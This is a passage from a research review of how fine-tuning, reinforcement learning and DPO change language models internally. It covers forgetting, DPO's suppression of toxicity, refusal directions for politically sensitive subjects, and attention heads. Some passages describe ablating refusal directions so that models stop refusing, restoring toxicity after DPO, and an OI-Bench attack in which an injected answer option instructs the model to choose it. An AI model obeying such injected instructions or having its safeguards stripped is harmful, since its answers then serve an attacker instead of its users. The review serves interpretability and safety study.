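These features also affected the output. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model, added some of them to the base model's activations, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Near the start of an answer, adding the half that looked most chat-specific reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. Over whole answers, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct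 accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did.

This evidence is consistent with post-training mainly adding ways of handling a conversation, but it doesn't rule out lost facts. A lost fact would be more likely to appear as a feature found only in the base model, and Minder and colleagues left those features largely unexplored. Their method also doesn't show whether a chat-only feature is new or is an existing feature that has become active in different situations. They found that the chat model's activations were larger overall. If the same is true of Llama and Mistral, it may help explain why activations from the post-trained models often failed in the base models.

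### SFT and reinforcement learning on the same problems

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare SFT with reinforcement learning. They trained two Qwen base models on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, either by SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions or by GRPO with a reward for correct answers. In both cases, the trained model shared most features with the base model. After SFT, many features seemed specific to the trained model and some to the base model, while few seemed specific to either after reinforcement learning.

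This result agrees in direction with Li and colleagues' controlled experiments, where SFT also disturbed more than reinforcement learning did. But Shi and colleagues' counts are unreliable because they used the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues had found to create false model-specific features. They also used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT, which could explain part of the difference. And because they used GRPO without an anchor and rewarded only correct answers, the comparison provides little evidence about preference training.

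Their test scores show how badly a benchmark can measure what a model knows. Closed-book tests ask questions without supplying a text that contains the answer. On three such multiple-choice tests, the models scored as follows:

| Model and test | Base | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, medical exams | 31.7% | 31.2% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, elementary science | 23.6% | 25.8% | 27.2% |
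| Qwen3-4B, common sense | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical exams | 33.7% | 31.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, elementary science | 28.4% | 26.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |

The smaller base model scored no better than chance on the common-sense questions, which have five options. It gained 30 points from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which could hardly have taught it much about everyday life. The base model probably already had much of the relevant knowledge but failed to use it on the test. The larger model's fall from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT could also be a failure to use what it knew, since its medical score fell by only 2.5 points.

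Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They identified a few dozen features that were more active after reinforcement learning, then tested the base models on questions that only the trained models had answered correctly. With these features amplified, the base models answered between 12% and 56% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and test. However, on a question with four options, a model that switched at random from its wrong answer to one of the other three would be right a third of the time, so only the largest gains are clear evidence that the base model had knowledge it didn't use.

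### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Concern about forgetting dates back to the first use of RLHF for chatbots. OpenAI described InstructGPT's losses on public language tests as an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability that accompanies better behaviour. In SQuAD and DROP, two of the affected tests, the model answers questions about a supplied passage, so lower scores don't necessarily mean that it had lost facts. Scores partly recovered when OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the training, but this doesn't reveal the cause either, since the text could have restored lost information or kept the model using information it still had.

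Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO without an anchor, and varied the training settings over dozens of runs. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on unrelated tests of knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions. At the same performance on the new task, models trained with GRPO had forgotten much less than those trained with SFT.

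The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. In the classifier, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. This supports the view that the size of an update is a poor predictor of how much a model has forgotten.

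Shenfeld and colleagues also used the classifier to test whether distance from the starting model matters more than the algorithm. For each handwritten digit, the classifier could answer with any digit that matched it in being odd or even. They worked out which set of correct labels would keep the model closest to its starting distribution, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So how much forgetting SFT causes depends on how far the example answers are from what the model would have said.

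They also prove that, under certain conditions and with a reward of 0 or 1, reinforcement learning reaches the distribution closest to the starting model among those that always give right answers. That distribution keeps the starting model's relative odds between right answers, and the RLHF optimum approaches the same distribution as β shrinks towards zero. In practice, the unanchored models of Li and colleagues often moved away from those odds, so real training can depart from the tendency the proof describes.

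One of these experiments comes close to isolating preference training. On the science task, Shenfeld and colleagues also used SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers as DPO does. SimPO moved the model further from its starting point than reinforcement learning did and caused about as much forgetting as SFT. A version of reinforcement learning that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO. They conclude that learning from the model's own answers, rather than from bad examples, protects earlier abilities.

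If this holds for human preferences, RLHF should cause less forgetting than DPO trained on other models' answers. But SimPO has no reference model to limit drift, and the training pairs contrasted right answers with wrong ones, rather than answers people preferred with ones they liked less. The starting model had also already been post-trained.

A more direct test is possible because the Tülu 3 release includes checkpoints from just before and just after DPO. Researchers could repeat Du and colleagues' patching and Nief and colleagues' weight swaps on those two checkpoints, using facts that the earlier one is known to get right.

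## How DPO reduces toxic output without deleting what produces it

Researchers have studied the effects of a single round of DPO in most detail for toxic language, meaning insults, swearing and sexual remarks. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium to produce less of it and traced how the model avoided it. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it. Later experiments support the view that the ability remains in the weights, but show that the bypass explains only a small part of the drop in toxic output.

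### Finding the value vectors that promote toxic words

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. Lee and colleagues first trained a probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, using a public dataset of 561,808 comments. The probe's input was the last layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment's tokens. The probe correctly classified about 94% of held-out comments, and its weight vector, W, serves as a direction for toxicity in the residual stream.

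Lee and colleagues then ranked the value vectors by how closely their directions matched that of W. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, and kept the top 128. To see which words a value vector v promotes, they took its dot product with each token's output vector e. A neuron with activation m multiplies a token's unnormalised probability by exp(m e·v), so when m is positive, a large positive e·v makes the token more likely. Several of the vectors most similar to W promoted swearwords, and others promoted words such as "idiots" and "hypocritical".

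Lee and colleagues tested the direction on 1,199 prompts known to draw toxic continuations from language models, and scored the results with an automated tool. The original model's average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting a scaled copy of W from the last layer's residual stream reduced it to 0.245, and subtracting a scaled copy of one value vector from layer 19 reduced it to 0.305. Both directions therefore affect how toxic the output is. But the researchers chose how much to subtract, so the test doesn't measure how much the neuron in layer 19 normally contributes.

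### Training on matched pairs

To train GPT-2 with DPO, Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation in each pair by always choosing the most likely token. They generated the rejected one by using the probe to push the model's activations towards toxicity during generation. The model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3 on Wikipedia articles.

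The preferred answers were what the model would have written anyway, so the pairs taught it little except to avoid toxicity. This makes the cause of the change unusually clear. But the same probe was used to define the toxicity that training discouraged and to choose which value vectors to examine afterwards, so the results may not cover forms of toxicity that the probe missed.

After training, every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. A small change in the weights is weak evidence alone that knowledge survived, but Lee and colleagues also checked the toxic value vectors directly. These had hardly moved, so they still promoted the same words.

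Their neurons had become less active, however. Their key vectors k had hardly changed either, so the weaker match x·k had to come mainly from a change in the residual stream x. Let δ be the trained model's residual stream minus the original model's, at the same layer and for the same prompt. The match then changes from x·k to

(x + δ)·k = x·k + δ·k

If δ·k is negative, the neuron fires less. At layer 19, δ pointed in a similar direction for many different prompts. Lee and colleagues call δ an offset that moves the residual stream out of the region where the toxic neurons fire.

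### Why the value vectors moved the opposite way

The offset at layer 19 builds up over the layers before it, which contain almost 78,000 MLP neurons. To the researchers' surprise, most of the neurons' value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in the direction opposite to δ.

The activation function explains this. GPT-2 uses GeLU, defined as

GeLU(z) = z Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged, but GeLU(−1) is about −0.16 and GeLU(−2) about −0.05. An inactive neuron therefore has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. Suppose that its activation is −0.1 and that training moves its value vector by 0.01 in the direction opposite to δ. The neuron multiplies this change by −0.1, which reverses its direction and adds 0.001 along δ. A thousand such neurons add a full unit.

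Gradient descent produces this pattern automatically. When training pushes a layer's output in direction d, the gradient for each value vector is proportional to its neuron's activation m, so a small step changes the vector by a positive multiple of m d. The neuron multiplies that change by m again, so its output moves by a positive multiple of m² d. Since m² is never negative, even neurons whose value vectors move away from d push the output towards it.

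Lee and colleagues suggest that the anchor kept the changes small and spread them over many layers. They did not test this by training a model without an anchor, and their learning rate of 0.000001 would also have kept each step small. Another possible cause is the cancellation between the two answers' gradients that Sasaki and Sato describe.

Lee and colleagues also restored the trained model's original level of toxicity, which is strong evidence that DPO had not removed its ability to produce toxic text.

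### How much the toxic neurons explain

Toxicity fell along with the toxic neurons' activations, but Lee and colleagues had not measured how much of the drop in toxicity was caused by the lower activations. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, measured this with activation patching. The team ran DPO with the same pairs on GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, and trained a toxicity probe for each model.

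The researchers took the 256 neurons in each model whose value vectors were most similar to the toxicity probe. In the original model, they set these neurons' activations to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. It should have produced most of the reduction if DPO worked mainly by quietening toxic neurons.

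Patching more than 256 neurons doesn't remove the shortfall. Yang and colleagues also patched every neuron that had a positive activation, a value vector pointing towards toxicity, and a smaller contribution to toxicity after DPO. These are all the neurons that fit the original account, and there are tens of thousands of them in each of the larger models. By their scores, patching them reproduced about 41% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 2% to 7% in the other models. These percentages are rough because the effects of different neurons don't simply add up. In Mistral, patching the 256 neurons reduced toxicity more than patching this much larger set.

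### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues then measured how DPO changed each MLP neuron's contribution to the toxicity direction. They multiplied the neuron's average activation by its value vector and projected the result onto the probe's direction, before and after training. In each model, between 52% and 58% of the neurons contributed less toxicity after DPO and the rest contributed more, so the overall improvement was the difference between two large opposing changes.

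A neuron's contribution depends on which way its value vector points and on whether its activation is positive or negative. The neurons that came to contribute less toxicity therefore fall into four groups:

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Contribution before DPO | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Adds toxicity | Activation falls, so it adds less |
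| Towards toxicity | Negative | Reduces toxicity | Activation becomes more negative, so it reduces toxicity more |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Reduces toxicity | Activation rises, so it reduces toxicity more |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Adds toxicity | Activation rises towards zero, so it adds less |

The original account covers only the neurons in the first row. Those in the last row are easy to miss because their value vectors don't favour swearwords. But a negative activation reverses a vector's sign, and Yang and colleagues found value vectors that favour swearwords when reversed. In GPT-2, 87% of neurons had a negative average activation, and those in the last row made up half of all the neurons that contributed less toxicity after DPO. Patching the neurons in the first and last rows together lowered GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.216, almost the same as DPO's 0.210.

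In the three newer models, about half of the neurons had negative activations, and the four groups were closer to equal in size. These models compute each activation as the product of two numbers, one of which can freely take either sign. Negative activations can therefore be large, so unlike in GPT-2, they don't necessarily mean that a neuron is inactive.

Patching all four groups reproduced most or all of the improvement. The toxicity scores below come from a different automated tool than Lee and colleagues used, so they aren't comparable with the earlier figures.

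| Change to the original model | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching can do better than DPO because the four groups include only neurons that moved in the helpful direction, which leaves out the opposing changes that DPO also made. Patching the remaining neurons instead raised toxicity in every model, to 0.853 in GPT-2. The four groups are therefore a way of sorting more than half of the MLP neurons after the fact, and not necessarily four separate mechanisms. The grouping also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2, about 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one and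 away from it on another.

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction would reduce toxicity according to the probe. They did this without using any activations from the trained models. The change reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and slightly or clearly more in the other models, though the generated text overlapped somewhat less with the real continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Very small changes across many neurons can therefore reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

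### What remains of the bypass account

DPO leaves the toxic value vectors almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the vectors before and after DPO in all four models. DPO slightly rebalances what a very large number of neurons add to the residual stream. DPO does offset the stream, but steering it around a few toxic neurons is not the main way DPO works, because most of the offset's effect on the output doesn't pass through those neurons.

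Evidence from other languages seems at first to support the original account. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train the multilingual model mGPT on the English pairs from Lee and colleagues. Averaged over 17 languages, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. They found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that each promoted toxic words in several languages, and DPO reduced their activations in all the languages. Lowering the 36 activations by hand cut average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032.

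But this shows only that suppressing a few neurons strongly enough can make a model less toxic, not that DPO's smaller changes to those neurons caused the improvement, which is what patching tests. Still, in the multilingual result, training in one language changed behaviour in the others. That is easier to explain if DPO acted on a shared representation of toxicity than if it taught the model to avoid particular English words.

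The change may be less evenly spread than the four groups suggest. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three models of about 7 billion weights with SFT and then with DPO on human judgements of harmlessness. They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the SFT and DPO versions, regardless of what the neurons promote. As the SFT version wrote, they copied in the DPO version's activations for the top 20,000 neurons, 3% to 6% of the total. This closed 81% to 102% of the gap in safety scores on one set of harmful prompts and 71% to 82% on another. Copying the activations of 20,000 random neurons had no effect. The few per cent of neurons that change most may therefore be nearly enough to explain DPO's effect, even though the few hundred chosen for their toxic vocabulary are too few.

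This study can't show whether DPO would leave value vectors unchanged if it could alter them, because training could change only one scaling factor per neuron. It does show that DPO can make a model much safer without changing any value vector.

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) go much further in *D-STEER*, arguing that DPO changes how models behave but not what they believe. They compared the final-layer activations of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model before and after DPO. The changes pointed in nearly the same direction across prompts, with cosine similarities to their average mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. This resembles the common offset in GPT-2 but only weakly supports a claim about belief. Their derivation considers a single choice between two next tokens and predicts a direction that depends on those tokens, so it doesn't explain why all prompts should share one direction. A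 shared shift at the last layer also reveals little about what earlier layers still retrieve.

### Whether toxicity is a good model for factual knowledge

Toxicity is mainly a property of how a text is written, and it may be unusually easy to separate from the rest of what a model knows. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2's activations for matched toxic and non-toxic texts. The two strongest directions in the differences corresponded to swearwords and insults, and the next two to general topics such as politics. The researchers therefore model an activation as the sum of a part shared by all text, a toxic part and a part for the context.

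They use this separation to do what DPO doesn't, which is to remove the toxic part from the weights. If P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the toxic directions, they replace the matrix V of an MLP's value vectors with

V_edited = (I − P) V

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. After the edit, the value vectors in that layer can no longer write anything along the chosen directions. This is a useful contrast with DPO, which leaves the value vectors almost as they were and changes how strongly the model uses them.

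An offset that works for toxicity would not work for changing a fact. Making swearwords less likely helps after almost any prompt, so the same offset can be used for all of them. But "Paris" is the right answer to some questions, and an offset that made it less likely everywhere would damage every use of the word without removing the link between France and its capital. To change that fact, training would have to alter how the model responds to a particular combination of subject and relation. Fact-editing methods show that small updates can do this, but the toxicity experiments don't test whether DPO does.

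The training data also did little to reward changes in the models' factual knowledge. Every preferred answer was the original GPT-2's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and every rejected answer was generated to be toxic. Real preference data, however, can reward a confident false answer over a hesitant correct one. Yang and colleagues expect similar groups of neurons to appear when DPO contrasts factual answers with misinformation, but they leave testing this to future work.

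Toxicity may not be a typical target of safety training. Chen and colleagues looked at the words promoted by the neurons that mattered most for harmlessness and found nothing related to safety. Some neurons promoted words about food, and others promoted conjunctions or closing brackets. Toxicity was easy to study because some value vectors promote swearwords, but other kinds of behaviour may have no equally obvious counterpart in the weights.

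The few direct measurements of other abilities are mixed. Li, Yong and Bach tested the multilingual model BLOOM-7B1 on multiple-choice questions about science, everyday situations and academic subjects in four languages. No score changed by more than 0.7 percentage points after DPO, though the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 49.2% to 14.5%. The scores on academic subjects were only 27% to 29% before DPO, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so that test could hardly have detected a loss. Sasaki and Sato found that DPO on GPT-2 interfered with other tasks up to 35 times less than SFT did.

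In Yang and colleagues' experiments, however, DPO roughly doubled Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text and raised Gemma's by about 70%, compared with 7% for GPT-2. Their learning rate was ten times higher than Lee and colleagues'. Patching the four groups left Llama's perplexity unchanged, so the increase came from something other than the changes that reduced toxicity. Nobody has tested whether these models lost facts or only moved away from encyclopaedic style.

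*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) offers a parallel in which DPO seems to make a model use a representation more. The paper compares four checkpoints of OLMo 2 32B, from the base model to the finished one. At each checkpoint, it adds a vector for valence, meaning how positive or negative an internal state is, and measures how strongly the model's choices follow it. The effect increased markedly at the DPO stage, which suggests that DPO connected an existing representation to the model's choices. The vector came from the finished model, so a poorer match with the earlier checkpoints could account for part of the increase.

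The findings on toxicity probably apply better to whole subjects that a chatbot declines to discuss than to single facts. A refusal, like a polite tone, can be the right response to thousands of different prompts, so training can produce it through a change shared across many prompts, without altering the individual facts the model has learned.

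## How attention heads and later layers decide between answering, refusing and evading

A chatbot that declines to discuss a whole subject has to link detecting that subject to a type of response. Frank calls this step between detection and output routing. If post-training changes only routing, models that detect a subject equally well could still respond to it differently, and changing some part of the network should change the response without damaging what the model knows.

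Test scores fit this account. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes models trained to decline questions about an image when it gives too little evidence for an answer. SFT and ORPO, a method that combines SFT with preference pairs, brought refusal rates to between 83.9% and 94.9%. DPO brought them to 31.1% and 40.4% in two InternVL3 models and 88.7% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Yet accuracy on a broad test of questions about images changed by at most 2.15 percentage points, and no model refused any of 176 requests to describe an image. A loss of knowledge large enough to explain so many refusals would probably have lowered the test scores, though the test can't show that the models kept every fact.

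### Similar detection, different responses

Frank tested nine open-weight models from five developers on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang. His probes also worked on topics left out of their training, which probes trained on shuffled labels can't do, so they picked up something the topics share.

The high accuracies on left-out topics come from each model's best layer, which Frank chose after seeing the results. When averaged over a fixed band of middle and later layers, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 78.8% in GLM-4, from 99.0% to 83.3% in Phi-4-mini, and by less than about six points in the other models. The sensitive prompts also all involved China, so the probes may have detected the country rather than the sensitivity of the subject.

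Models with similar detection gave very different responses. Human raters labelled 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models, and an answer could have more than one label:

| Model | Accurate | Party propaganda | Evasive | Refusal | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
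| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

In a fifth model, Yi-1.5-9B, probes detected the political subjects, but the model refused none of the English prompts and only 6.2% of the Chinese ones. Frank considers this a clear case of detection without routing, although he excluded Yi from his main results because of problems with the data.

The best evidence that a model kept the facts comes from GLM-Z1. It gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 English prompts but refused some Chinese prompts about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The language of the question changed the response, so missing knowledge can't explain the refusals.

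Since Frank did not compare the models' answers with those of their base versions, the differences may not come from post-training. A model trained on a lot of Chinese text may have learned official accounts of these events during pretraining.

### What changing one direction shows

Researchers have studied routing most closely through the refusal direction, usually calculated as the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that weakening this direction in a model's activations makes refusals rarer. The newer paper identifies several distinct directions that change the refusal rate in much the same way but produce different styles of refusal. A single direction may therefore control how often a model refuses without fully determining how it refuses.

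Frank calculated a similar direction for political sensitivity and removed it from the activations of four models. He reports that GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini then answered accurately, while Qwen3-8B mostly gave fabricated answers.

The result for the first three is weaker than it sounds. Human raters judged 32 of their answers from before the change and 32 from after it:

| Answer | Before | After |
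|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| Partly accurate | 15.6% | 21.9% |
| Evasive | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| Invented or off-topic | 15.6% | 12.5% |

This amounts to two more accurate answers, two more partly accurate ones and two fewer evasions. The three models had already answered about half of the questions accurately. The experiment shows that they could still recall the facts without the political direction, but it provides little evidence that the direction had been suppressing those facts.

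Qwen3-8B, by contrast, described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and only 1% of its 96 answers were accurate. Frank classed 72% as invented, which combines wrong events (39%), wrong dates (20%) and generic text that no longer addressed the subject (14%). He concludes that facts and policy are entangled in this model, so removing the signal for a sensitive subject also removes information about what the subject is.

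This is plausible, because a direction calculated from prompts about particular events will partly represent those events. A direction averaged over eight topics lowered Qwen3-8B's refusals only from 23.6% to about 18%, whereas one calculated from Tiananmen prompts stopped nearly all its refusals about Tiananmen. But the intervention on Qwen3-8B also subtracted more than the whole component along the direction, which reversed the component's sign and could by itself have disrupted the model. To check this, Frank applied the same intervention along the model's refusal direction for harmful requests. None of the 48 resulting answers described a wrong event, which is evidence against general damage, but none was accurate either.

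In four of five models, the political direction was almost at right angles to the refusal direction for harmful requests, so the two policies may work separately. In the fifth, GLM-4, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 in an early layer when Frank used prompts on a few narrow topics, but only 0.16 with a broader set.

Such estimates need many prompts. Frank first estimated 0.83 for Yi using eight pairs of harmful and harmless requests, but the estimate fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found refusal directions more stable, with similarities above 0.9 between resampled estimates in most of the models it tested.

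Frank also found a similarity of only 0.004 between the political directions of Qwen3-8B and GLM-4, and inferred that each developer's training produced its own routing. But separately trained models have no common coordinate system, so their directions would be nearly at right angles even if both models routed the subject in the same way.

### Fewer refusals and more slanted answers

A model can stop refusing a subject without becoming more informative about it. Frank compared four Qwen models on 16 Chinese prompts. An automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the slant of each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts).

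| Model | Release | Refusals | Average slant of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose from 6.2% to 25% and then fell to zero, while the slant increased throughout. On matched questions about Western events, such as the Kent State shootings, all the models scored close to 1.

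The trend is based on few prompts and an imperfect judge. Two of the answers from Qwen3.5-9B were short scripts that the judge also described as similar to refusals. In a related task, Gemini labelled 43 answers as evasive, and a human rater agreed about only 14 of them. Small samples can also be unreliable. In Frank's own larger survey, Kimi-K2 seemed to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than matched Western ones when tested with eight prompts, but the difference was nine points with 32 prompts.

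Still, the scores of 5 are so far from the matched questions' scores that the judge's errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Counting only refusals would have made the two newest models look like the least restricted of the four.

### A gate head and its amplifiers

Finding a direction shows that a signal affects the response, but not which components produce it. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, searched for those components using political prompts in Qwen3-8B and harmful requests in Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B. He describes a "gate" attention head in a middle layer that starts the routing, and later "amplifier" heads that strengthen the signal towards refusal.

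The main test is activation patching of one head between a sensitive prompt s and a matched harmless prompt c. Let ℓ(p) be the average negative log-probability per token of the model's answer to c when prompt p comes before it. This answer is normally less likely after the sensitive prompt, by a gap of

G = ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)

Head h is partly necessary for the difference if replacing its activations during the run on s with those from c shrinks the gap. It is partly sufficient if replacing its activations during the run on c with those from s makes the harmless answer less likely. Frank expressed both effects as a share of G. He then switched off the best candidate for the gate and measured whether selected later heads contributed less to refusal.

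| Model | Necessity of the gate | Sufficiency of the gate | Later heads that contributed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The effects are small, but in Qwen3-8B the combined effect was larger than in any of 10,000 comparisons with randomly reversed signs. Switching off the gate in this model weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. The gate attended mainly to the sensitive word, while the amplifiers attended mostly to formatting and position. The gate's direct contribution to the probability of refusal was under 1%, and 291 of the model's 1,152 heads contributed more in absolute terms, so a search for the heads that most directly promote refusal would have missed it.

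The test may measure more than routing. The two prompts in a pair concern different subjects, so even a model with no policy of refusing would often be less likely to give the answer to one prompt after reading the other. A head that only carries the subject to later positions, as heads do in factual recall, could score on both measures. Qwen3-8B also refused only nine of the 120 political prompts, by an automated count, so the measurements mostly come from prompts it answered.

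Effects on the actual responses were uneven. In Phi-4-mini, human raters judged 33 responses under each condition. The unchanged model refused all 33 requests, and with the gate head altered it refused 32, a difference too small to show an effect. When Frank altered ten heads spread over several layers, the model refused only eight. In Gemma 2 2B, altering a group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29. These results fit a process spread over many components better than one controlled by a single component.

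MLPs also contribute to refusal, accounting for about 23% of the direct contribution across varied prompts and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. Swapping the activations of the most influential MLP layers had a larger internal effect than swapping those of the gate, though this compares whole layers with one head. Frank has not identified the MLP features involved.

The full set of causal tests covers only these three models. In nine others, with 2 to 72 billion weights, Frank found candidate heads but did not test whether later heads depended on them.

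### Partisan structure behind neutral answers

Post-training can also make answers more balanced without making the model decline the question. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam had trained a probe on the Instruct model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic tweet, the probe ranks them correctly about 93.5% of the time. The probe's weight vector defines a partisan direction, and projecting an activation onto it gives a partisan score.

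Tam then gave both models 84 unfinished sentences. The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, and the Instruct model's from −0.011 to 0.388. The standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.07. The answers changed too. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the Instruct model described the proposal neutrally.

In Li and colleagues' terms, lower variance would be rescaling if the model still used the partisan direction in the same way. Tam makes the stronger claim that post-training cut the connection between that direction and the model's text, which would be rerouting. The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks one model's activations into features as a crosscoder does for two models. On these prompts, five features that responded to recognisable partisan arguments were occasionally active in the base model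 but never in the Instruct model. Adding the directions of two such features to the activations made the base model's text more partisan, while the Instruct model's text stayed balanced.

The probe's success on the tweets shows that the Instruct model's activations still distinguish the parties' language, even though its answers no longer take sides. This is better evidence that the model kept its partisan structure than the result Tam emphasises, that the added features shifted the partisan score equally in both models. Adding a fixed vector to an activation changes its projection by a fixed amount in any model, so the equal shift does not show that the structure survived.

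The connection also seems to have weakened rather than disappeared. In Tam's earlier work, amplifying the whole partisan direction could reverse the same Instruct model's stance. At equal strength, the whole direction shifts the score at least eight times as far as either feature does, so the Instruct model may just need stronger amplification. Since the probe was trained only on the Instruct model, the base model's wider range of scores may partly reflect something other than partisanship. Tam attributes the change to RLHF, but the comparison between the base and Instruct models covers all of post-training.

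### Whether preference training changes where heads attend

A few studies bear on attention in the literal sense. In *OI-Bench*, Liou, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an extra option containing an instruction to choose it. They then trained Qwen3-8B to ignore such options, using either DPO or PPO with another language model as the judge. The extra option turned a right answer into a wrong one in 18.3% of cases before training, 15.4% after DPO and 14.3% after PPO.

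Just before the answer, many heads in the deep layers of the original model drew more heavily on the extra option than on the other four. DPO and PPO both reduced this imbalance, DPO by shifting attention in a smaller set of heads and PPO by acting more evenly across the deep layers.

This is direct evidence that attention changed, but not that the change improved the answers. Training adjusted both the attention and the MLP matrices, and a head can attend differently only because earlier MLPs changed its input. Liou and colleagues did not restore the old attention patterns to see whether the errors returned.

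Preference training may change attention very little across a whole model. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares models' attention patterns to identify which model another was derived from. Versions of Llama-2-7B trained with PPO or DPO had similarities of at least 0.9992 to the original. But the method has to recognise a model even after further training, so it may not detect the small differences that matter for a particular behaviour.

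Different preference methods may also change a model's representations in different ways. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used probes, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders to compare six methods in three model families. PPO and SimPO largely preserved the geometry of preference-related representations, whereas DPO and ORPO rotated and weakened some features. Neither result shows that information disappeared, but an account based on one method or one model may not hold for others.

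### Training only some of the heads

If attention heads are enough to change a model's behaviour, training them alone should produce that change. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, instruction-following and coding. They ranked the heads by the size of their gradients before training, then trained only the top or bottom half. The table gives accuracy on test questions similar to those in training.

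| Model and task | Before | Bottom half | Top half | All heads | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 26.6% | 30.9% | 36.7% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | 41.7% | 47.0% | 57.3% | 60.2% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 53.7% | 57.8% | 59.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 42.4% | 50.8% | 56.9% | 53.5% | 58.2% |
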